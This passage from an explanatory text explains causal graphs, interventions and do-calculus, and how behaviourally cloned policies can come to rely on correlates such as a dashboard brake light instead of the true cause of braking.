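# Causal graphs and how learned policies mistake correlates for causes

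## Causal graphs and cloned policies

Imitation learning builds a controller for a car, a robot or a game character from recordings of someone who already does the task well. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits a rule that predicts the demonstrator's action from what the demonstrator could see at that moment, then uses that rule to choose actions. Because the rule is fitted only to predict, it may rely on whatever made the demonstrator act or on something that merely tends to accompany the action, and the recordings often contain little that distinguishes the two. With causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, we can state the difference exactly and work out when it matters.

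### Behavioural cloning

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities of actions. The expert is the person or program whose behaviour is copied, such as a human driver. Demonstrations are recorded pairs (x, a), where x is an observation and a is the action the expert took. Behavioural cloning trains a policy π on those pairs by supervised learning, the same way a network is trained to label photographs. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) trace the method to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964.

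Training looks for the policy with the smallest average loss over the N recorded pairs:

loss(π) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(xᵢ), aᵢ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for a single prediction. For a continuous action, such as a steering angle, the usual penalty is the squared error, (π(x) − a)². For a discrete action, such as braking or not braking, it is the cross-entropy, −log π(a | x), which is large when the policy gave a low probability to the action the expert took.

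With enough data and a flexible enough network, cross-entropy training pushes the policy towards P(a | x), the frequency with which the expert took action a when the observation was x. Suppose an observation occurs 100 times in the demonstrations and the expert brakes 90 of those times. A policy that assigns probability p to braking has an average loss of −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p) on that observation. With natural logarithms, the loss reaches its minimum of about 0.33 at p = 0.9 and is about 0.47 at the overconfident p = 0.99. (Squared error pushes the policy towards the expert's average action for that observation.) Neither target includes the reason the expert braked. An observation that contains only a reliable symptom of the braking can yield predictions as good as one that contains its cause, and the loss has no term that favours the cause. This is what de Haan and colleagues mean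 when they call such models non-causal.

### Causal graphs and structural causal models

A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether the driver is pressing the brake (1 or 0), the distance to the next car, or the colour of a traffic light. A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y wherever X is a direct cause of Y, which makes X a parent of Y. Following the arrows forwards from X leads to its descendants, and following them backwards leads to its ancestors.

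The graph must also be acyclic, which *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) defines as having no path along the arrows from a node back to itself. In driving, braking changes what the driver sees, which in turn changes the braking. The standard way to represent this feedback without a cycle is to give each variable a separate node at each time step. The brake at one step and the brake at the next are then different nodes, and no arrow points back in time.

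The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If a graph contains a pedestrian and a brake pedal but not the driver's foot, the arrow runs straight from pedestrian to pedal. Adding the foot replaces that arrow with two, pedestrian → foot → pedal, and neither graph is wrong. A missing arrow from X to Y means that changing X would make no difference to Y if the other variables in the graph were held fixed.

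A structural causal model adds the mechanics. For each variable Xᵢ it supplies a function

Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

where Uᵢ is a noise term that stands for everything outside the graph that affects Xᵢ. The graph holds less information than the equations, because it shows which variables enter each function and leaves out what the function does with them. The equals sign also has a direction. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, give the example of a device that adds two input voltages, X₃ = X₁ + X₂. The rearranged equation X₂ = X₃ − X₁ is just as true of the device, yet the output voltage does not cause the input. Only the first equation belongs in the model, because only it remains a correct guide when someone reaches in and sets a variable from outside, an operation written do(X = x).

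The diagrams come from biology. Wright (1934), in *The Method of Path Coefficients*, dates his method to 1918, with fuller versions in 1920 and 1921, and says its purpose is to relate the correlations between variables to the functional relations among them. The historical article *Wright's path analysis* notes that this came about two decades after Galton and Pearson discovered correlation, and that correlation coefficients are essential to the method. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which give each node of a graph the probabilities of its values given its parents, and proposed a graphical test for independence called d-separation. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, three philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, set out axioms that connect causal graphs with probabilities and used them to build algorithms that search for a graph in data. The Stanford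 Encyclopedia calls their book and Pearl's later work the two most influential in the field.

### A car with a brake light on its dashboard

de Haan and colleagues illustrate their subject with a car whose dashboard has an indicator that lights up when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the indicator is on. The example has become a stock one: *GABRIL* (2025), a paper on using an expert's gaze to train better imitators, tells it with a traffic light as the true cause of the braking. The version below is constructed. Nobody measured its numbers, which serve only to keep the arithmetic short.

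Time runs in steps. At each step t there are four variables, each equal to 1 or 0.

| Variable | Meaning of the value 1 | Where the value comes from | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hₜ | a hazard is on the road ahead | if Hₜ₋₁ = 0, a hazard appears with probability 0.02; if Hₜ₋₁ = 1, it leaves with probability 0.08 | Hₜ₋₁ |
| Aₜ | the expert brakes | Aₜ = Hₜ | Hₜ |
| Lₜ | the dashboard light is on | Lₜ = Aₜ₋₁ | Aₜ₋₁ |
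| Cₜ | the camera reports a hazard | equals Hₜ with probability 0.95, otherwise the opposite | Hₜ |

Over a long drive, hazards must appear as often as they disappear. If q is the share of steps with a hazard, then 0.02(1 − q) = 0.08q, so q = 0.2. Hazards last 12.5 steps on average, and the clear stretches between them average 50 steps. The camera's errors are independent of one another and of everything else. For simplicity, braking does not affect the hazard, though real braking changes what the car meets next. The light lags the brake by one step to make the order of events clear, whereas the indicator in de Haan and colleagues' version comes on immediately.

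In the graph, the hazards form a chain, … → Hₜ₋₁ → Hₜ → Hₜ₊₁ → …. Each hazard also has an arrow to the expert's braking at the same step and another to the camera reading. Each braking action has an arrow to the light one step later. There are no other arrows. In particular, none runs from the light Lₜ to the next braking action Aₜ, because the equation for Aₜ contains only the hazard. The expert is watching the road, so it would brake at the same moments even if the bulb burned out.

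No arrow runs from the camera to the expert's braking either. The policy's inputs in training are the camera reading and the light, (Cₜ, Lₜ), and neither causes the action it has to predict. This differs from the general setting of de Haan and colleagues, in which some unknown part of the recorded state causes the expert's action and the rest consists of what they call nuisance variables. The camera reading is an imperfect proxy for a cause that the recordings leave out.

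### The Markov condition and the factorisation

The causal Markov condition connects the arrows with probabilities. Under this condition, every variable is independent of all variables that are not its descendants, given the values of its parents. Two variables are independent when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. In the car example, the condition implies that once the present hazard Hₜ is known, the camera reading, the light and the whole history of earlier hazards do not help predict the expert's braking.

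From this follows a compact formula for the probability of any complete set of values:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

In a graph without cycles, the variables can always be listed so that causes come before their effects. The rules of probability alone then give the joint probability as P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, with each variable conditional on everything earlier in the list. The earlier variables include all of a variable's parents and none of its descendants, so under the Markov condition each variable needs to be conditioned only on its parents. A simulator can therefore produce realistic data by filling in the variables in causal order, using only the parents' values to generate each one.

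For the car over two steps, with the variables Hₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Hₜ, Lₜ, Cₜ and Aₜ, the product has six factors. When all six variables equal 1, there is a hazard at both steps, the car brakes at both, the light is on and the camera is correct. The probability of this case, with the factors in the order just given, is 0.2 × 1 × 0.92 × 1 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.1748. An arbitrary distribution over six yes-or-no variables takes 63 separate numbers to specify, while the factorised one takes 11, or fewer if we leave out those that are exactly 0 or 1.

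The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Pearl and Verma proved in 1991 that the condition holds in any acyclic structural causal model whose noise terms are independent of each other. For other systems, it is an assumption. The car example is built to meet the theorem's requirements. The condition would fail for a graph of only the recorded variables (camera, light and action), because the hazard influences all three and would be missing from the graph. The encyclopedia represents a missing common cause with a double-headed arrow between the variables it affects.

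A less obvious failure comes from describing a cause too coarsely. The philosopher Wesley Salmon offered a pool table as a counterexample to the condition. If we know only that the cue ball struck at least one of two balls, learning that one ball dropped into its pocket changes the probability that the other did too, although neither ball affected the other. Spirtes and colleagues reply that "a collision occurred" describes the common cause incompletely, and that the dependence would vanish if we knew the cue ball's exact momentum. The same could happen in the car. If the expert braked only for near hazards, and the variable H recorded only whether a hazard was present, then a lit indicator would be evidence that the hazard had been near a moment ago, and so would help predict the braking even with H known.

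Some philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright, hold that the condition need not be true of genuinely indeterministic systems, and certain quantum experiments do appear to violate it. Spirtes and colleagues don't think this is enough reason to give it up elsewhere. Their best argument is that randomised experiments depend on it. If a randomly assigned drug could be correlated with recovery with no causal connection behind the correlation, we could learn nothing about the drug from the experiment. Keeping the condition seems right for cars and robots, where the practical worry is the ordinary one of an unrecorded common cause.

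### Chains, forks, colliders and d-separation

Applying the Markov condition to one variable at a time does not make every independence obvious. d-separation is a rule for reading independences off the graph. It applies to paths, which are routes between two variables along the arrows, regardless of which way the arrows point. The rule depends on how the arrows meet at each intermediate variable M.

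In a chain (X → M → Y), X affects Y only through M. The earlier hazard leads to the earlier braking, which turns on the light. X and Y are correlated, but fixing M removes the correlation.

In a fork, X ← M → Y, a common cause M makes X and Y vary together although neither affects the other. M is called a confounder, as the hazard is for the expert's braking and the camera reading. Fixing M removes the correlation, as it does in a chain. The chain X → M → Y, its reverse X ← M ← Y and the fork therefore all imply the same pattern of dependence and independence, so no one can tell from that pattern alone which of them produced the data.

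A collider, X → M ← Y, behaves the opposite way, because learning about the common effect M can make two independent causes dependent. Suppose two fair coins are tossed independently and an alarm sounds if either lands heads. The alarm sounds in three of the four equally likely outcomes, and the first coin is heads in two of those three, so given the alarm, each coin is heads with probability 2/3. That probability drops to 1/2 if we also learn that the other coin is heads, and rises to 1 if we learn that it is tails, because something must have set off the alarm. Spirtes and colleagues use Pearl's example of a car that will not start, where finding that the battery is fine makes an empty tank more likely. Indirect evidence of the common effect also makes the causes dependent. A neighbour's complaint about the noise would link the two coins, though less strongly than the alarm itself if neighbours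 sometimes complain for other reasons.

Let Z be the set of variables whose values are known. A path between two other variables, X and Y, is blocked if it contains either a variable in Z that is not a collider on that path, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If every path between X and Y is blocked, Z d-separates them, and they are independent given Z. Spirtes and colleagues compare a path to a pipe with a valve at every variable. The valves at colliders start closed, the others start open, and learning a variable's value flips its valve.

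Exactly one path joins the dashboard light to the expert's present action:

Lₜ ← Aₜ₋₁ ← Hₜ₋₁ → Hₜ → Aₜ

The path between the light and the action contains a fork at the earlier hazard and no collider, so it is open when nothing is known, and the light and the action are strongly correlated. The expert brakes at 20% of all steps, at 92% of the steps when the light is on and at 2% of the steps when it is off. The last two figures are the chances that an earlier hazard has stayed and that a new one has appeared. Knowing the present hazard Hₜ blocks the path, because Hₜ lies on it and is not a collider. The expert brakes when a hazard is present and does not brake when there is none, whether the light is on or off, so once Hₜ is known the light gives no further information about the action.

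*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard in this example as a hidden confounder of the brake and the indicator. It also calls the indicator the confounding variable, which is a looser use of the term because the light does not cause the braking.

Knowing the camera reading Cₜ, by contrast, does not block the path from the light to the action, because Cₜ is a side branch off Hₜ and does not lie on that path. The policy in training has the camera reading but not the hazard itself, so the light still carries information about what the expert is doing, and a cloned policy can learn to use it.

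Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, a 1988 workshop paper that went online in 2013, prove that every independence found by applying d-separation to a properly constructed graph holds. They add the variables one at a time in causal order and check at each step that the new independences follow from the old ones by four elementary properties of independence, such as symmetry (if X is irrelevant to Y, then Y is irrelevant to X). Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, another paper from that period, prove that no other criterion finds more valid independences than d-separation. They also show that for every acyclic graph there is some probability distribution with exactly the independences that the graph displays.

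### Faithfulness

That last result does not guarantee that a given set of data comes from such a distribution. The Markov condition implies only independences, never dependences, so the data may contain additional independences that the graph does not imply and that hold only by numerical coincidence. Faithfulness is the assumption that the causal graph implies every independence in the data. People who try to recover a graph from data usually need this assumption, because they have to treat a missing correlation as evidence of a missing arrow.

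Spirtes and colleagues reproduce an example of a violation from Kendall's statistics textbook of the 1940s. In it, 100 of 150 treated patients and 200 of 300 untreated patients recover. Both rates are two thirds, so treatment and recovery are independent. But among the men, 67% recover with treatment and 56% without it, while among the women, 67% recover with treatment and 83% without it. If treatment affects recovery in these opposite ways, the graph has an arrow from treatment to recovery, but the pooled figures don't show it because the two effects cancel. For linear models, Spirtes and colleagues prove that the parameter values that produce such exact cancellation form a set of measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random from any continuous distribution would produce it with probability zero.

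Exact copying between variables is a more common source of trouble. In the car, the expert brakes exactly when there is a hazard and the light repeats the brake exactly, so in a complete log the earlier hazard, the earlier braking and the present light would be three identical columns of zeros and ones. Once the earlier hazard is known, neither the earlier braking nor the light can vary, so the two are trivially independent even though an arrow joins them. The graph does not imply that independence, so the car violates faithfulness. Spirtes and colleagues extend d-separation to such systems by also treating a path as blocked if the known variables determine the value of any non-collider on it, including either endpoint.

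These particular coincidences would disappear if the expert occasionally missed a hazard and the bulb occasionally failed. Without such lapses, no statistic computed from the three columns can show which of them drives the others. The time stamps show that the light comes on after the brake is pressed, but the hazard and the braking fall in the same step, so the time stamps can't show which came first. If someone pressed the brake on an empty road, the light would come on one step later and no hazard would appear.

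## Observing a variable and setting it

Pressing the brake on an empty road is an intervention, a change made to one variable from outside that leaves the rest of the car alone. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines do(X = x) as replacing the function that normally produces X with the constant x and keeping every other function the same. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X, because X no longer depends on its parents, but keeps the arrows out of X, because its effects still respond to it. P(y | do(x)) is the ordinary probability of Y = y in this altered model. P(y | x) is the share of cases with Y = y among those in which X happened to equal x in the original model.

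### The truncated factorisation

Setting X removes X's own factor from the factorised joint probability and changes nothing else:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ), taken over every variable except X

The formula, called the truncated factorisation, holds for combinations in which X has the value x. All other combinations have probability zero.

Suppose someone disconnects the dashboard light from the brake and wires it to a battery, so it is always on, while the expert keeps driving. This removes the factor P(Lₜ | Aₜ₋₁). The camera is irrelevant here, so four cases remain, one for each combination of the earlier and the present hazard. The expert brakes in the two cases with a present hazard.

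| Earlier hazard | Present hazard | Probability of this case with the light on, normal wiring | Probability of this case, light wired to the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.184 | 0.184 |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016 | 0.016 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 |
| no | no | 0 | 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784 |
| Total | | 0.2 | 1 |

With normal wiring, the light is on at 20% of steps, and the expert brakes at 0.184 / 0.2 = 92% of those. With the battery, the light is on at every step, and the expert brakes at 0.184 + 0.016 = 20% of them. The same calculation for a dark light gives 0.016 / 0.8 = 2% when we merely observe that it is off, and again 20% when someone has removed the bulb:

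- P(brake | light on) = 0.92 and P(brake | light off) = 0.02
- P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake | do(light off)) = 0.20

When the brake controls the light, the light is evidence of whether there was a hazard a moment ago, and hazards tend to persist. If the light is wired to a battery instead, it no longer provides this evidence, so the expert brakes at the usual rate. More generally, if two effects share a cause and neither affects the other, setting one does not change the probabilities of the other.

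### When observing and setting agree

For some pairs of variables, observing one and setting it give the same probability for the other. The light comes on whether the expert brakes or a passenger stamps on the pedal, so P(light on | brake) and P(light on | do(brake)) are both 1. The probabilities differ for hazards on the road. One step after the expert brakes, the probability of a hazard is 0.92, but one step after the passenger stamps on the pedal at a random moment, it is only 0.20, because braking does not put pedestrians on the road.

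The graph shows for which pairs of variables observing one and setting it give the same probabilities for the other. A backdoor path from X to Y is a path that begins with an arrow into X. If every backdoor path is blocked without conditioning on any variable, then P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x). There is no open backdoor path from the brake to the light, but there is one from the brake to the next hazard, through the earlier hazard that made the expert brake. Randomised experiments work because they remove backdoor paths. When a coin toss decides who takes a drug, the coin is the drug's only parent, so no backdoor path leads from the drug to recovery.

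A confounder of X and Y creates an open backdoor path. Without an experiment, we can still find the effect of X if we have recorded variables that block the path. A set Z meets the backdoor criterion if it contains no descendants of X and blocks every backdoor path from X to Y. The ban on descendants keeps us from holding fixed the very steps by which X affects Y, or from conditioning on a collider that X helps to cause. When Z meets the criterion, the adjustment formula gives the effect:

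P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values z of Z

Ordinary conditioning has the same form as the adjustment formula, but with P(z | x) in place of P(z). It weights each group by its frequency among the cases with X = x, whereas adjustment uses the group's overall frequency.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half have mild cases, and doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases but only 20% of the mild ones. Among the severe cases, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Among the mild cases, 90% recover with it and 80% without it. The drug raises the recovery rate by ten points in both groups. Yet only 58% of all treated patients recover (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%), against 72% of untreated ones (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80%), because most treated patients are severely ill. If we weight the two groups equally, to match the hospital's patients, the recovery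 rate is 70% with the drug and 60% without it.

In the car, adjusting for the present hazard recovers the battery result from ordinary recordings. Once the present hazard is known, the light makes no difference to the braking, so P(brake | do(light on)) = 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.20. The earlier hazard also blocks the only backdoor path, but adjusting for it fails because the recordings contain no steps where the light is on without an earlier hazard. Researchers usually rule out this problem by assuming that every combination of the recorded variables has a probability above zero. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, call this positivity assumption crucial in the literature on these problems.

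Adjusting for the camera reading gives 0.52 with the light on and 0.07 with it off, but the correct value is 0.20 for both. The camera reading is a noisy copy of the hazard, so adjusting for it removes only part of the confounding.

### Do-calculus and identifiability

If every variable in the graph has been recorded and positivity holds, the truncated factorisation gives the effect. The difficulty arises when the data cover only some of the variables, as *Quantum Causal Models* (2019) explains in its review of the classical theory. Pearl calls a quantity identifiable under a set of assumptions, such as a graph, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and give the same probabilities for the recorded variables also give the same value for that quantity. If two such models give different values, no amount of data of the same kind can determine which value is correct.

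Do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in 1995, consists of three rules for turning expressions that contain do() into expressions that don't. We check whether a rule applies by deleting certain arrows from the graph and testing for d-separation. In all three, we are predicting Y given that we have set X and observed W, and the rule lets us change how a further variable Z appears in the expression.

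1. We may ignore an observation of Z if X and W d-separate Z from Y once the arrows into X are gone.
2. We may treat setting Z as if it were observing Z if X and W d-separate them once the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z are gone. Only the backdoor paths from Z are then left, so the condition says that all of them are blocked.
3. We may ignore the setting of Z if X and W d-separate them once the arrows into X and into Z are gone. (If Z is a set of variables, those that are ancestors of something in W keep their incoming arrows.)

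Once we delete the arrow into the light, the light is not connected to any other variable at the present step, so P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake) by the third rule.

The adjustment formula takes a few more steps to derive. Summing over the values of Z gives P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)). The first factor equals P(y | x, z) by the second rule, since Z blocks the backdoor paths. The second factor equals P(z) by the third rule, since Z contains no descendants of X.

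Pearl proved the rules valid and conjectured that they were sufficient. Huang and Valtorta, and separately Shpitser and Pearl, proved the conjecture in 2006. They showed that if no sequence of steps using the rules removes every do() from a causal effect, the effect is not identifiable from observational data. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012), the online version of one of these proofs, adds that the earlier graphical tests, including the backdoor criterion, all follow from the three rules.

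The guarantee can fail when the data come in separate tables that each cover only some of the variables. Kivva and colleagues construct a case in which three tables, each covering two of four variables, determine the joint probabilities of a pair that no table contains, but no sequence of do-calculus steps and standard probability rules derives them. They also confirm that the 2006 result holds for a single table of all the recorded variables, which is the usual situation with demonstrations.

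### Why data alone do not fix the graph

All of this takes the graph as given. For two variables the data can never supply it, because any joint distribution factorises both ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The first product describes a model with the arrow X → Y, and the second describes a model with Y → X. The light and the expert's action at the same step are a convenient example because the figures of 20%, 92% and 2% are the same whether we predict the action from the light or the light from the action. Three graphs fit these figures exactly.

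| Graph | Chance of braking if someone switches the light on | Chance that the light is on if someone presses the brake |
|---|---|---|
| light → braking | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| braking → light | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| light ← hidden cause → braking | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Two graphs over the same variables are Markov equivalent if d-separation gives the same independences in both. This happens exactly when they join the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders whose parents are not joined to each other. The graphs X → Y and Y → X are equivalent, as are the two chains and the fork, but a collider is equivalent to none of them. If we assume faithfulness, data can therefore determine the direction of some arrows. When two independent variables become dependent once we know a third, the arrows must point towards the third.

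Other assumptions can distinguish between graphs that imply the same independence relations. The simplest is time order. The light at a given step is already on or off when the expert acts, so the expert's braking at that step can't have caused the light's state, which rules out the second graph in the table.

Assumptions about the form of the equations can also help determine which way an arrow runs. Suppose X and U are independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and Y = X + U. If Y is 0, then X must be 0, but if Y is 1, X could be either. No equation of the form X = g(Y) + noise, with the noise independent of Y, can reproduce this, so if we assume additive, independent noise, we can conclude that the arrow runs from X to Y.

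The assumption that there are no hidden common causes can also rule out some causal models. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, with numbers filled in, starts with Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V, where U and V are noise. Substituting for Y gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. Replacing the equation for Z with this one leaves the correlations among X, Y and Z unchanged. But raising Y by one unit from outside raises Z by three in the original system and has no effect on Z in the new one. The noise terms in the new system, U and W, are correlated, which would mean that Y and Z have a hidden common cause. An analyst who assumes there are no such causes can reject the new system without an experiment.

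Suppose the car's log contains the light and the braking but not the hazard. Excluding hidden causes would then leave only the graph in which the light makes the expert brake, which is wrong. An expert who ignored the road and braked with probability 0.92 when the light was on and 0.02 when it was off would produce any given log of an entire drive with the same probability as the real expert. Wiring the light to a battery so that it stays on would distinguish the two, since the real expert would brake at 20% of steps and the other at 92%.

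An experiment need not completely control the variable. Eberhardt and Scheines, whose work the encyclopedia entry describes, study soft interventions, which add variation from outside while the variable's normal causes keep working. One example is giving randomly chosen people extra income on top of what they already earn. A fault that occasionally lit the car's bulb at random would also be a soft intervention.

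### Interventionism and the charge of circularity

Interventionism, whose best-known defender is the philosopher James Woodward, holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X, in suitable background conditions, would change Y. In an earlier version by Menzies and Price, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B.

Woodward's objection is that an action can be free and still be a bad experiment. A barometer does not cause storms. But if an experimenter looks up the air pressure and freely chooses to set the dial to match, the dial will go on predicting storms. Woodward therefore defines an intervention by its causal properties, with four conditions on whatever does the intervening. For a test of whether the dashboard light makes the expert brake, they come to this:

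- The intervention alone determines whether the light is on, so the brake no longer has any say.
- It has no other route to the expert. A passenger who shouts while switching on the light fails this condition, because the expert may brake at the shout.
- Nothing that affects the braking by another route causes the intervention. A passenger who switches on the light on seeing a pedestrian fails here, as the barometer experimenter does.
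- It leaves the other causes of braking as they were.

These conditions don't require a person to set the variable. A short circuit that occurs at random moments could meet them as well as an experimenter could, and the account also applies where no human could act. For example, there may be no way to change the moon's pull on the sea without disturbing the tides in some other way, but we can still use Newtonian physics to calculate what would happen to the tides if only the pull changed.

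The standard objection is that the account is circular. To manipulate something is to cause it to change, so a definition of causation in terms of manipulation assumes what it is supposed to define. Woodward admits this and says that critics have, if anything, understated the circularity, because all four conditions are causal. He replies that none of the conditions requires us to know whether X causes Y. We can check how the bulb is wired and whether the expert can hear the passenger before we know whether the light affects the braking. Otherwise, it would be hard to see how anyone ever learned a causal relationship from an experiment.

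He also argues that a circular account can have content, since its implications can conflict with those of other theories. On this account, a gardener's failure to water a plant is a cause of its death, because watering would have prevented it. Such omissions are not causes under theories that require a continuous physical process from cause to effect.

The reply works for anyone who wants to know what a causal claim commits them to and how to test it, but it doesn't help someone who wants causation explained in non-causal terms. Woodward (2015) accepts this limit and presents interventionism as a contribution to method, not a theory of what causation ultimately is. Strandin, in the abstract of a seminar at Stockholm University, says that many critics consider the circularity fatal, and proposes restating the theory so that nobody can mistake it for a definition. The methodological reading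 is enough for this subject, because the calculus starts from a causal graph and is not meant to derive one from non-causal facts.

Nancy Cartwright objects that the account treats one test for causation as the whole meaning of causation, when contact in space and time or the transfer of energy may matter as much. Woodward agrees that the account has a single criterion, but he asks for a realistic case in which another criterion gives a better answer, and says she has not supplied an uncontroversial one.

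### Variables with no well-defined intervention

Some variables are hard to imagine setting. *Causal Diagrams* quotes the statistician Paul Holland's slogan, "no causation without manipulation". In the best-known dispute, over obesity, Hernán and Taubman (2008) argue in *Does obesity shorten life?* that studies of body mass index and mortality leave their causal question undefined. A person could lower their index to the same value by diet, exercise or liposuction, and each method may affect lifespan differently. If so, P(death | do(index = 20)) has no single value.

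*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that if only variables with well-defined interventions could be causes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol would no longer count as causes of disease, which would contradict the field's successful practice. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) add, in their *Authors' Reply* to a group of critics, that the demand for well-defined interventions is unclear because nobody has said what makes an intervention well defined.

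Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, answers that do(x) describes an ideal change in which X takes the value x and everything else in the model keeps responding as before. It never referred to a practical method of making that change. In his example, the pressure in a tyre can change only if the volume, the temperature or the amount of air changes too, yet tyre pressure clearly affects how bumpy a ride is.

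*On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) shows how the effect of a variable can be useful and testable even when no one can set that variable directly. If a diet can affect lifespan only through cholesterol, and cholesterol has no effect on lifespan, then the diet has none either, whether or not anyone can set cholesterol directly. Under suitable assumptions, the graph also yields a prediction for a randomised trial of the diet, and the trial can refute it.

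Pearl's reply works for variables that are precisely defined but that we can't set directly. It is weaker for a variable that lumps different conditions together, and he grants that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity. The hazard variable in the car example has the same problem. Setting H to 1 could mean putting either a pedestrian or a cardboard box in the road, and an expert might brake hard for the pedestrian but steer around the box. Setting the light is unambiguous, since it takes only a wire and a battery.

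### Replacing the driver: do(π)

Putting a trained policy in charge of a car is also an intervention, and its target is the action. It doesn't fix the action at a constant, because the policy chooses differently at different moments. The natural extension is do(π), which deletes the expert's rule for choosing actions and puts the policy π in its place at every step. If the policy sees the camera reading and the light, the probability of a whole drive becomes

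P(drive | do(π)) = ∏ P(hₜ | hₜ₋₁) P(cₜ | hₜ) P(lₜ | aₜ₋₁) π(aₜ | cₜ, lₜ)

with one group of four factors for each step t and suitable starting values. In the demonstrations, the last factor was P(aₜ | hₜ). The arrow from the hazard to the action disappears, and arrows from the camera and the light take its place. Setting the action to a constant is the special case in which π always picks the same action. The new graph is still acyclic, because the light at one step affects the action at that step, which affects the light only at the next.

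Every other mechanism keeps its probabilities, but probabilities that are not mechanisms can change. For example, a policy that ignores the light and brakes exactly when the camera reports a hazard will brake at 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 23% of steps, and a hazard is really present in 0.19 / 0.23, or about 83%, of those steps. When the light comes on one step later, the chance that a hazard is present is 0.83 × 0.92 + 0.17 × 0.02, or about 0.76, compared with 0.92 under the expert. The light now predicts hazards less reliably, even though the road, the camera and the wiring are the same and only the policy has changed.

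This description of deployment is accurate only if swapping the driver changes nothing but the rule for the action. Cartwright made the general point about social policies, which in practice may alter many other things, some of them unforeseen. Pearl answers in the obesity article that the calculus can handle such compound changes if the model includes them. If other drivers behave differently around an automated car, the model must include that change as well as π.

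In the 2019 article Pearl compares this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and seeing what follows. The program can learn the consequences of actions it has tried, but it needs a causal model to predict the consequences of actions it hasn't. A program trained by behavioural cloning has tried no actions itself, since all its data come from the expert's choices. In the car example, the expert's data are enough to predict a drive under do(π), because the expert's braking reveals every hazard and the example assumes that braking never affects the hazards. On a real road braking does affect them, and recordings of an expert who always brakes in time don't show what happens when the car keeps driving towards a pedestrian.

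## How a cloned policy comes to rely on a correlate

The formulas for a drive under do(π) and for the demonstrations differ in only one factor, the rule that picks the action. In the car example, because of this difference, the most accurate predictor of the expert's braking never brakes when it is used as the policy.

### What the loss depends on

With an unlimited supply of demonstrations, the cloning loss becomes

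loss(π) = Σ P(x, a) ℓ(π(x), a), summed over all observations x and actions a

In this formula, the loss depends on the expert only through P(x, a), the joint distribution of observations and actions. If two experts brake for different reasons but produce the same joint distribution, every policy has the same loss on both. An input can lower the loss whenever it carries information about the action that the other inputs lack. The dashboard light carries such information because the camera is sometimes wrong.

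Two inputs may also predict the action equally well, in which case the loss doesn't favor either one. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl is always next to the cup. Suppose the bowl is always 10 cm to the left of the cup. Then "reach for the cup", "reach 10 cm to the right of the bowl" and "reach for the midpoint between those two targets" all fit every demonstration perfectly. If someone moves the bowl to 40 cm left of the cup, the second rule misses the cup by 30 cm and the third by 15 cm.

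Dai and colleagues give a general version for linear policies. Let the rows of a matrix X hold the recorded inputs, and let the demonstrated actions be XW*, where W* contains the human's true weights. If some inputs are exact linear combinations of others, there are nonzero matrices V with XV = 0, and the weights W* + V reproduce the demonstrations as well as W* does. A policy with these wrong weights still acts correctly as long as new inputs keep the same linear relations to one another. They write that any correlation between inputs has this effect, which is too strong. If the bowl's distance from the cup varied even slightly, enough noise-free demonstrations would determine the weights uniquely, though with noisy demonstrations the estimates could still be far off.

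When several rules work equally well, the one a network learns depends on how training proceeds. Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of classifier training, that the network learns a spurious feature faster than the real one early in training if the spurious feature is simple enough by comparison. A lit bulb at a fixed place on the dashboard is a far simpler pattern than a pedestrian, whose position and appearance vary.

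### What changes when the policy acts

In a rollout, the policy chooses the actions and receives the observations that result. The light now follows the policy's own braking, so what it indicates about the road depends on why the policy braked a step earlier. The same is true of every other variable downstream of the action. In de Haan and colleagues' general diagram, the previous state and action together influence all the present state variables, so a new policy changes the inputs it will act on next.

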